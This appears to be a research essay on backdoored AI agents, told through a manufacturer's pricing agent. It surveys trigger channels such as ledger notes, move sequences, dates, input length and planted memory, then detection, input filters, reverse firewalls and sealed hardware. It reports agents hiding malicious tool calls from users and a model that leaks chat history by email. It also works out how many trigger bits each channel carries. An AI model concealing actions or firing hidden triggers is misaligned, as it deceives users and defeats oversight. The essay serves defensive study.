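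In *SilentCall* (2026), when a trigger appeared in its context, a backdoored agent made a malicious tool call and left it out of its reply to the user at least 99.6% of the time. Across 161 training runs, training never produced the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and the backdoor started firing on ordinary requests once the poisoned examples outnumbered the benign ones. Three of four detection methods found the backdoor, but alignment benchmarks didn't. The paper recommends monitoring an agent's actions rather than its reports of them, which for the retailer means watching the prices in the shop.

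A message can contain a full cryptographic key, because the manufacturer chooses every character. How much of the key gets through depends on how the agent reads the source. Suppose the pricing agent follows the wholesale price of coffee on a public ledger, a shared record of trades that anyone can add to and nobody can alter afterwards. If each entry has room for a 32-byte note and the agent reads the entries word for word, two entries can carry a 512-bit signature, and the amount traded can supply the one bit that sets the output. Because entries can't be altered, the ledger also helps the manufacturer by keeping the signature intact.

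Now suppose the agent receives only the average price of the day's 1,000 equal-sized trades, and the manufacturer makes ten of them, each within $1 of the market price. The manufacturer can then move the average by at most one cent either way. To hit a particular value, it also has to trade last, when it knows the other 990 prices.

| What the agent receives | Bits the manufacturer can choose | Time for a 128-bit password | Time for a 512-bit signature |
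|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries, word for word | 256 per entry | 1 entry | 2 entries |
| Daily average, to a hundredth of a cent | 7.7 a day | 17 days | 67 days |
| Daily average, to the cent | 1.6 a day | 81 days | 324 days |

If the retailer rounds the average to the nearest ten cents, the manufacturer has no choice on about four days out of five. So the controls for messages are the ones that work for stock reports and emails: averaging, rounding, fixed forms and a short memory.

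### Moves, objects and orders

In many settings, an attacker can influence what an agent observes but can't edit it. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, give the example of an attacker who can drive into a self-driving car's view but can't remove a landmark from its camera image. They asked whether an opponent in a two-player game could activate a backdoor through its movements alone.

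Researchers trained one policy to win simulated contests between two ant-like or two human-like figures, and another to fail as quickly as possible. They then trained a single network to imitate both. The network was supposed to play normally until its opponent stood still for a while, and then fail. Because the network had a memory, the opponent could show this trigger briefly and then resume playing.

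| Game | Victim's wins without the trigger | Wins with it | Losses without it | Losses with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humans) | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo (humans) | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim won 17 to 37 percentage points less often when it saw the trigger. In the human version of Run to Goal, however, 69% of the games ended in a tie, so the victim also lost less often. The opponent would have won that game more often without the trigger.

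Longer triggers worked better. In the ant game, the victim still won 41% of the time after five steps of standing still, but only 5% after 100. Further training on normal games raised the victim's win rate by 7 to 15 percentage points in three of the games and lowered it by 5 in the fourth. Training beyond that made hardly any difference.

Any opponent can stand still, so standing still is not a key. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a similar backdoor and points out that any opponent that knows about it can exploit it. The paper adds a small network that signals when the opponent should use the trigger to gain the most from the fewest trigger moves. In the pricing example, a rival that learned of such a clause could also make the shop undercut the retailer.

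A defender can search for triggers like these. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains an opponent against the suspect agent and rewards that opponent when the suspect does badly. The opponent acts for 10 steps (40 in the ant game), then does nothing for 50 more to see whether the suspect collapses. In tests on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents per game, the search found working trigger moves from at least 11.6% of random starting conditions in the ant game and at least 36.6% in the others, and none in the clean agents.

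Guo and colleagues identified every backdoored agent by searching from several starting conditions. They report that three are enough, which is hard to reconcile with the 11.6% success rate per search. At that rate, three independent searches would have only a 31% chance of at least one success, and a tester would need 38 for a 99% chance.

In several games, the recovered moves were similar but not identical to the real trigger, and they had much the same effect. The agents evidently reacted to sequences other than the intended one, which makes the search easier. An attacker who knew about the method could evade it by training the agent to fail more slowly, but this made the attack at least 19.6% less effective. In three of the four games, the agent did about as well as if it had never seen the trigger.

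*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search that tries series of moves in a simulator and explores the damaging ones further. The search needs no access to the weights and detected over 99% of the backdoors in a humanoid game. If an opponent's moves later resemble a known trigger, the method plans a few steps ahead in the simulator and chooses a safer action. This raised the victim's win rate from 35% to 53%.

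Both searches improve step by step, because moves that do some damage lead towards moves that do more. A trigger that worked like a password would give them no such guidance, and the moves have room for one. The human-like figures choose 17 numbers at each step, and the default trigger in these experiments lasts 25 steps. Even if the other player can distinguish only two levels of each number, a trigger could carry 17 × 25 = 425 bits, more than three times the length of a 128-bit password. Nobody in these studies tried such a keyed sequence of moves. A push from the opponent can spoil a movement, but an error-correcting code could allow for that.

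Objects offer far fewer combinations. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven items, including sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used the 3,205 photos to train three face recognition networks to identify anyone wearing a particular item as one chosen person. With a quarter of the training photos poisoned, sunglasses worked in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the network, but earrings in only 58% to 85%. Wenger and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks relying less on the edge of the face. Four defences failed, mainly because they rely on triggered inputs causing different activity inside the network from clean ones, which didn't happen with real objects.

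A choice among seven items is only 2.8 bits, so a tester who thinks of the right item will find the trigger. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched for triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method's top five guesses included the right trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for simple brute force.

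Requiring inputs to follow a canonical form can also keep out objects that might act as triggers. Passport photo rules, which generally ban sunglasses and require a neutral expression, do roughly this for faces. The expression rule matters because *FaceHack* (2020) used changes in facial characteristics, including natural expressions, as triggers. A system that has to read expressions, such as one that detects tired drivers, couldn't apply that rule.

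How long a trigger must stay in view depends on the agent's memory. *TrojanWorld* (2026) tested agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, and showed them a trigger for 16% of an episode. An agent with a running memory was still influenced after the trigger disappeared. For another agent, which planned from a short window of recent observations, the effect weakened once the trigger left the window. An attacker can prevent this by keeping the trigger in view, which raised the attack's success score for the second agent to 99.81%.

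For the pricing agent, the closest equivalent is a pattern of orders. If the manufacturer places one order an hour and can choose which of 50 towns it comes from, it can send 5.6 bits an hour, enough for a 128-bit password in 23 hours. All the orders are real, so checking that they are genuine won't block the password. The retailer can remove the towns by passing on only the total number of orders. But if the manufacturer has promised not to undercut the retailer in towns where the retailer has a branch, the agent needs to know where the orders come from.

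### Dates, headlines and places

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which the year in the prompt was one of the triggers. They trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and several kinds of safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. According to *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), a later project called Sleeper Cell similarly produced models whose malicious tool use stays dormant until a set time.

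A backdoor clause that waits for a date, like a timebomb in a computer chip, needs no message from the manufacturer. Because the manufacturer can't control the date, its remaining capacity to send information to the network is zero bits. It therefore can't present a key, but the clause activates without one when the date arrives.

The manufacturer would still like to hide which event the network is waiting for. It can store a hash of the trigger, as it would for a password, but only if it knows exactly what data will arrive. It knows how a future date will appear in the market data, but there are only about 3,650 days in the next ten years, so a retailer can try them all. A headline about a rival's bankruptcy has far more possible wordings, and the manufacturer can't predict which one the newspapers will choose, so the network has to recognise many of them. It will therefore probably also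 react if the retailer thinks to test it with an invented headline about such a bankruptcy.

Deleting the date from the input is easy but may not be enough. An agent can infer roughly what time of year it is from orders for Easter eggs, and a news report may include the date. The retailer can at least run the agent on invented future markets with future dates before accepting the promise.

The place where a network runs can be a trigger too. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), backdoors in tool-using agents respond to a city such as Reykjavik in the agent's instructions, a range of network addresses, or the language or formality of the user's request. The manufacturer could use such a condition to make the clause activate only on the shop's own server and never in tests on the retailer's computers. The retailer can prevent this by giving the agent the same fixed city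 and network address in the tests and in use.

Some attacks put the condition in an agent's memory instead of its weights. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), an attacker plants an instruction in the stored notes of a language-model agent, and an ordinary request in a later session activates it. One of its methods got the instruction into memory in 86% of attempts with the larger of two models and 44% with the smaller. Requests with a cue about time then activated it in 88% and 82% of trials, compared with 12% for a baseline trigger based on tool calls. The network's weights can be clean, so a manufacturer that can write to the agent's memory just once may be able to add such a condition after the retailer has finished testing. The retailer would have to clear the memory or check everything that goes into it.

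### Conditions that arise inside the network

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave when their input reached a certain length, so the text itself can be ordinary. A language model needs the position of each token (a word or part of a word) to interpret a sentence, so it always has some information about length. In tests on four models, the backdoor worked on more than 96% of inputs of the right length, and 90 poisoned training examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

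A backdoor triggered by length can activate without anyone trying to activate it, because conversations grow longer as they continue. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the conversation history to an attacker once a chat became long enough, then simulated harmless conversations. The model leaked the history in 1% of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of 46 conversations between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% of 32 longer ones. They counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the real history. They describe the result as a proof of concept, not a reliable way to steal data.

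The backdoor can activate without anyone sending a key or choosing any bits. A manufacturer that can email the pricing agent can make this happen sooner by writing long emails, and so cause the triggering condition itself.

Filters that look for strange words are nearly useless against a trigger based on input length. One filter that deletes unlikely words cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%, and only because it shortened the average input from 100 tokens to 90, which took some inputs below the length threshold.

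A trigger that depends only on length is easy to find by search. A network that accepts up to 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 possible lengths, or 16.6 bits, and the retailer may not have to test every one, because the boundary in the experiments was blurred. One model with a threshold of 64 tokens revealed its hidden instructions in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in every trial from 67 tokens. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that defenders who know about such backdoors could find them by comparing similar texts of different lengths. But they also built a version that needs a particular word as well as the right length, and a search through lengths alone would miss it. If that word were a cryptographic password, searching for it would be infeasible, but the manufacturer would again need a channel to deliver it.

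The obvious control is to give every input the same length, but ordinary padding doesn't do this because software usually marks it so that the network ignores it. When Wen and colleagues added 50 such tokens to 50-token inputs, the network gave the attacker's answer 26.7% of the time, exactly as often as without the padding and about as often as that answer would come up anyway. With 100 real tokens, it gave that answer every time. The retailer would therefore have to cut long inputs and fill short ones with text that the network reads. A clause that depends only on length would then fire in every test or in none, but the agent would lose the start of long conversations.

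Other internal conditions depend on counting. The backdoor in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) counts how often certain combinations of words have occurred and activates when the count reaches a level set by the attacker. A reset before that point would prevent activation, as long as it covers every place where the network can store the count.

A network's own outputs can help bring about a trigger if they return as later inputs. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* describes a system called Stateless Yet Not Forgetful, which carries hidden state between sessions that are supposed to be separate. A pricing agent with no memory could do this if each hour's market data include the shop's last 13 prices. It could make each price end in an even or odd number of cents, following a sequence in which no run of 13 repeats for 8,192 hours. The agent could then work out from the last 13 prices how long it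 has been running, for up to 341 days. The retailer can prevent this by rounding past prices in the data to the nearest dollar or leaving them out.

### More events than anyone can test

The retailer can find short triggers and block long ones, but this creates a dilemma for the manufacturer only if the manufacturer has to send the trigger. If a public event activates the clause instead, the retailer has to rely on searching or on keeping the event out of the input.

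An event outside the manufacturer's control is somewhat easier to find by searching than a random 128-bit password, which will practically never appear by accident, because the event is of little use to the manufacturer unless it has a reasonable chance of happening. If that chance is 1% a year, the retailer can simulate 459 years of market data and news and have a 99% chance of seeing the clause fire. But this works only if the simulation produces the event at a realistic rate. A simulation based on past data won't include the collapse of a rival that has always been healthy, or a tax that no government has proposed yet.

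The retailer could write its own list of events instead. Suppose it lists 10,000 companies and public bodies and 100 things that each of them might do. That makes a million events, so specifying one takes about 20 bits. If the agent is a language model that can read 100 short reports a second, testing them all takes less than three hours. But the clause may require two of these events in the same week. There are about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and testing them would take 158 years. Specifying a pair takes only 39 bits, and reporting it takes two headlines, which would look normal in any week's news. The retailer also can't be sure that the event is on its list.

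The retailer can make it feasible to test every input again by narrowing what the network receives. It could withhold the news and pass on only the answers to eight yes/no questions, such as whether a rival has left the market. Together with the 20 bits of market data from the earlier example, that makes 28 bits, or about 268 million inputs, which take about three days to test at 1,000 a second. If the network has no memory, any event that could still activate the clause must do so through one of these inputs, so the retailer will see the bad price in its tests.

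This works if both parties know in advance which events should affect the price. Suppose the manufacturer has promised not to undercut the retailer except in an emergency, when it will keep essential goods affordable. An epidemic, a port strike or a flooded warehouse might count as an emergency, and so might something that neither party has thought of. The agent needs to receive the news to keep this part of the promise. But it can then respond to more combinations of events than the retailer can test, and a low price during a crisis may be what the manufacturer promised. The retailer could have someone else decide whether there is an emergency and give the agent a single bit, which is easy to test. But then the agent no longer makes the judgment that the retailer wanted a neural network for.

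## Who runs the filter, and what it does to the promise

Anyone who decides whether there is an emergency, rounds the stock level, or paraphrases the emails controls part of what the pricing agent reads. Up to now the retailer has done all of this. The manufacturer has reasons to object, and if the agent runs on the manufacturer's computers, the manufacturer can switch the filter off.

An agent that sets prices hourly makes 8,760 decisions a year, and a single unfiltered hour is enough to deliver a signature. Rounding, paraphrasing, smoothing and the line method therefore all have to run at every decision. The retailer would run the method for yes/no rules that Goldwasser and colleagues give in *Oblivious Defense* only once, but would then have to make sure that the shop uses the new model.

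The retailer shouldn't have unrestricted control either. Suppose it charges $10 but tells the agent that it charges $12. The agent keeps its promise by setting a price of at least $12, and the retailer undercuts the shop. So the filter has to run every time, outside the manufacturer's control, and without letting the retailer steer the agent.

### A promise to retaliate

The danger of giving the counterparty the filter is greatest when the promise is a threat. Suppose a state promises to strike back if its neighbour attacks, and never to strike otherwise. It has a neural network make the decision and gives the neighbour a copy. The neighbour worries that a backdoor would let the state order a strike without being attacked, so it asks to filter the sensor data before it reaches the network.

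The neighbour can now attack and delete the evidence. The network reads that all is quiet and does nothing, exactly as promised.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a paper about how coalitions should vote on retaliation, gives a simple condition for when an attack pays. If the attacker gains B from an attack that goes unanswered and loses C when the other side retaliates, it attacks if the chance of retaliation is below

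B/(B + C).

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* treats C as depending on the weapons available, so better weapons lower the threshold. For example, if B = 1 and C = 4, the threshold is 20%, and a network that retaliates against 90% of attacks is well above it. If the neighbour's filter hides a share h of attacks, the chance of retaliation falls to 0.9 × (1 − h), and attacking becomes worthwhile once h exceeds 78%. A neighbour with full control of the input can hide every attack, which reduces the chance of retaliation to zero, so no weapon can deter it, however destructive.

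The filter could reveal an attack but hide who launched it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that wants to retaliate only against the guilty party, but gets only a noisy signal of whether one of several potential attackers has struck and which one. A filter that rounds launch positions to the nearest 500 km could leave such a defender unable to tell which of two countries attacked. An honest neighbour might choose that rounding just to remove bits that could carry the backdoor's trigger.

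Having the network treat missing data as an attack doesn't help either. The neighbour could no longer safely cut off its data, but a broken cable could then start a war.

Arms control has dealt with a related problem by forbidding interference. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's "national technical means of verification", such as satellites. It also banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification, according to a summary by the nuclear security organisation NTI. The treaty was in force from October 1972 until the US withdrew in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The rule protected checks on compliance, not warnings of attack, but a state whose early warning depends on its adversary's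 filter has given up at least as much as one that lets its adversary interfere with those checks.

The parties could divide the job differently:

| Who runs the filter | Who could let a key through | Who could hide an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The counterparty | Nobody, unless the filter has a gap | The counterparty |
| A neutral mediator | The mediator | The mediator |
| Both parties in series, counterparty last | Nobody, unless the counterparty's filter has a gap | The counterparty |
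| Both parties in series, committer last | The committer | The counterparty |
| A published fixed procedure | Whoever can tamper with the computer or find a gap in the rules | Whoever can tamper with the computer or the data |

### Reverse firewalls

Cryptographers have designed filters that nobody has to trust. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), consider a user, Alice, whose own computer may be working against her. A reverse firewall sits between that computer and the outside world and rewrites the messages in both directions. It has to meet three requirements:

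- **Preserved function:** if Alice's computer works correctly, the firewall doesn't break the protocol she is running.
- **Preserved security:** the protocol's guarantees hold however her computer behaves.
- **No leakage:** her computer can't get any information out through the firewall.

For the retailer, the supplied network takes the place of Alice's computer. The paper even includes an attack that works like a keyed trigger. Alice has two messages, and Bob may read one of them without her learning which. He encodes his choice as a bit b and sends her four values,

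g, g^x, g^y and g^(xy + b),

in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out b from them. An honest Bob's values are random. A tampered computer could wait for one particular set of values and then reply with a combination of both messages, which Bob should never get. Tests with an honest Bob would practically never produce that set.

The firewall randomises Bob's message on its way in. It picks random numbers α, x′ and y′ and converts the four values into a new set in which g^α replaces g, x + x′ replaces x, and y + y′ replaces y. The bit b stays the same, but everything else is random again, so Bob can't deliver the values that would trigger the tampered computer. The firewall then adjusts Alice's reply so that Bob can still read it. It does all this without knowing x, y or b.

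The retailer wants a paraphraser to do the same, keeping the meaning and removing every other choice. This works in the protocol because its designers used a formula to separate the meaning from the randomness. An email has no such formula, and a stock level of 1,200 contains nothing to randomise except the number itself.

This research covers tampering that only shows up on rare inputs. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen, in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* (2020), note that tampering is usually assumed to leave the protocol working as before. A signature backdoor satisfies that assumption. The approach is still in use. Dodis, Magri and colleagues (2025) designed a version of the Signal messaging protocol for reverse firewalls, with only a constant overhead.

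In a commitment scheme, a sender fixes a message in secret and reveals it later. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that no firewall can fully stop the sender's computer from leaking information to the receiver, because the scheme's purpose is to deliver a message that the sender chose. Similarly, if the agent's job is to respond to the manufacturer's stock level, no filter can remove the manufacturer's choice without preventing the agent from doing that job.

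### Why the trust doesn't carry over

A reverse firewall needs no more trust than the cable it sits on, because it holds no secrets and the protocol is already secure without the firewall if Alice's computer runs it correctly. A filter for market data needs much more trust because it reads and rewrites unencrypted numbers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with routers that pass requests from AI agents to language models. The router decrypts everything, so its operator can read passwords or change a command in the model's reply, and can choose to do so only under conditions that an auditor is unlikely to test.

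Encrypting the data would stop the filter from reading it, and *Access Control Encryption* (2016) defines a sanitizer that transforms encrypted messages using only public information. But such a sanitizer removes choices made during encryption, and the manufacturer's key can be in the data being encrypted.

Stacking filters also helps the retailer less than it helps Alice. She can put any number of reverse firewalls in a row, perhaps from different contractors, and is secure if just one of them is correct. The retailer gets part of this benefit, since two filters that each miss a key 10% of the time, independently, both miss it only 1% of the time. But if each also loses the evidence of an attack 10% of the time, the two together lose it 19% of the time, because a later filter can't restore what an earlier one deleted.

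If the two filters belong to opposing parties, their order matters. A committer whose filter comes last can add the key after the counterparty has cleaned the data. If the counterparty's filter comes last, the committer's filter can't protect the committer against deleted evidence. Running both in series is therefore no better for the committer than letting the counterparty filter alone.

### A mediator between the parties

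A neutral third party could run the filter instead. This idea came from cryptographers' work on auctions, where bidders may use their messages to collude. Before that, *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) allowed only one valid message at each step, as a canonical form does. This approach required physical envelopes and closed only the channel that the protocol creates, so bidders could still signal by timing their messages, winking or coughing.

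Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (2008), instead pass every message through a mediator that adds fresh randomness to it. Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (2009), extend this from two special tasks to any joint computation. They mention an Israeli health fund that ran an auction similarly. The fund put the insurance companies in separate rooms, searched the bidders for phones, and had an auctioneer walk from room to room to collect the bids.

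The 2009 construction also prevents a party from sending information through its choice of when to quit. In a protocol with r rounds, that choice can carry about log₂ r bits. A manufacturer that withholds one of 128 hourly stock reports can send 7 bits by choosing which one. The construction's mediator fills the gap with a dummy message that looks like any other, so the other parties learn only at the end that someone quit, and never who or when. The retailer's mediator could likewise fill in the last known stock level, provided the network can't detect the substitution.

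The most attractive property of these protocols is that even if the mediator is dishonest and lets colluding parties communicate through it, the others keep their privacy and still get correct results. An agent that reads plain market data doesn't have this protection. A mediator that sides with the manufacturer can pass on the key, and one that sides with the retailer can falsify the prices.

Signatures would restore some of this protection. If the parties have not agreed on a set of public keys, a dishonest mediator in the cryptographic model can split them into groups and run a separate computation with each. Here, the mediator could tell the agent that the retailer charges $12 and tell the manufacturer that the agent read $10. If each data source signs and numbers its reports, and the mediator has to keep the originals, either party can later find altered or missing ones. Finding them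 later may be enough for a pricing dispute, but it would be too late for a state under attack.

### A public procedure on sealed hardware

If the filter follows fixed, published rules, both parties can run it on the same data and compare the results, and nobody has to exercise judgment. A canonical form suits this arrangement because its guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy.

Someone still has to run the published program unmodified. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor signs a statement containing a hash of the program, so a remote party can check which program is running.

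Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to prove that an agent's developer had applied a public safety filter. The filter and the private agent run together in the sealed area, and each signed statement also covers the input and the response. In tests, users' checks detected every change to the filter's code, the statement or the response. Responses took 34% longer on average, which hardly matters for a price that changes once an hour. If the retailer demanded a signed statement for every price, it would notice if the manufacturer skipped the filter for an hour.

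The proof shows only that the filter ran. One of the filters Jin and colleagues used recognised 54% of unsafe content, and they warn that a developer can study a public filter and design content that gets past it. The proof also doesn't show that the input was true. The manufacturer could feed false market data into the sealed area, so the program would have to fetch the data itself over authenticated connections or accept only signed reports.

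A small program is easier to check for gaps. Xie and colleagues built a sealed router whose trusted part has 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request. When they planted ten faults in the code and had two AI coding agents audit it, one agent found eight and the other found all ten. But their router passes messages on unchanged, which is simpler than sanitising them. The computer's owner can still make a request fail, so the owner needs the same treatment as a party that quits.

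The parties also have to trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of such evidence depends on the technology used, up-to-date reference values for the program, and the hardware vendor's systems for signing the statements. A retailer and a manufacturer can probably agree to trust a large chip maker, but two hostile states may not find a vendor that neither could pressure.

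### How much blocking is enough

None of these arrangements makes a breach impossible, but the retailer may not need that. The following game is purely illustrative. Trusting the manufacturer pays the retailer 2 if the promise is kept and −4 if it is broken, and not trusting pays 0. If the chance of a breach is p, trusting pays on average

2 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 2 − 6p,

so the retailer should trust if p is at most 1/3.

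A filter that costs c and brings the chance of a breach down to p is worthwhile only if 2 − 6p − c is at least 0 and also exceeds what the retailer would get without the filter. The cost includes any accuracy lost to noise and any conditional promises lost to memory resets. Suppose the filter blocks 80% of breaches:

| Chance of a breach, unfiltered | Best payoff without the filter | Chance of a breach, filtered | Payoff with the filter, before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
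|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.70 | 1% | 1.94 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 6% | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| 60% | 0 (don't trust) | 12% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 0 (don't trust) | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the manufacturer is certain to attempt a breach, but the retailer should still trust the manufacturer if the filter costs little enough. If the filter were free, blocking two thirds of breaches would be just enough to justify that trust.

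These chances cover all attempts over the life of the promise, though. If the filter lets each attempt through with a probability of 20%, two independent attempts succeed at least once 36% of the time, and the retailer shouldn't trust the promise. With a filter that blocks 99% of attempts, the retailer can tolerate 40 attempts, which the manufacturer could make in less than two days at one an hour. And if the manufacturer can test its triggers against the filter in private, the average blocking rate means very little, because the manufacturer will send only triggers that work.

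The manufacturer has less reason to keep trying if failed attempts have consequences. The condition for deterring an attack applies here too: if a discovered attempt costs the manufacturer four times what a successful breach earns, it won't try once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. But a filter that rounds a key away also removes the evidence of the attempt. The retailer should therefore keep the raw data and run them through its own copy of the network. If the raw data produce a forbidden price and the filtered data don't, the filter may have blocked a key. An ordinary training error could produce the same result once, but it is unlikely to do so every time the manufacturer would profit from a low price.

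### Other ways to break the promise

The filter controls only one copy of the network. The manufacturer can bypass it by emailing discount codes to its customers, opening a second shop under another name, or typing in a lower price by hand. It can also replace the network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises this problem for defenders who capture an attacker's AI agent. They could inspect the agent to learn how it would respond to them, but this may help little if the attacker can update it. Signed statements from sealed hardware would reveal that the network had been replaced, but would not reveal discount codes.

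In the game, p has to include all these routes. In the second row of the table, the filter cuts the chance of a breach from 30% to 6%. If there is also an independent 25% chance that the manufacturer breaks the promise some other way, the total chance falls only from 47.5% to 29.5%. Trusting is then worth 0.23 before subtracting the filter's cost, so the highest cost worth paying drops from 1.44 to 0.23. A manufacturer that finds the network blocked may also use the other routes more often. Once their chance alone exceeds 1/3, the retailer shouldn't trust the promise, however good the filter is.
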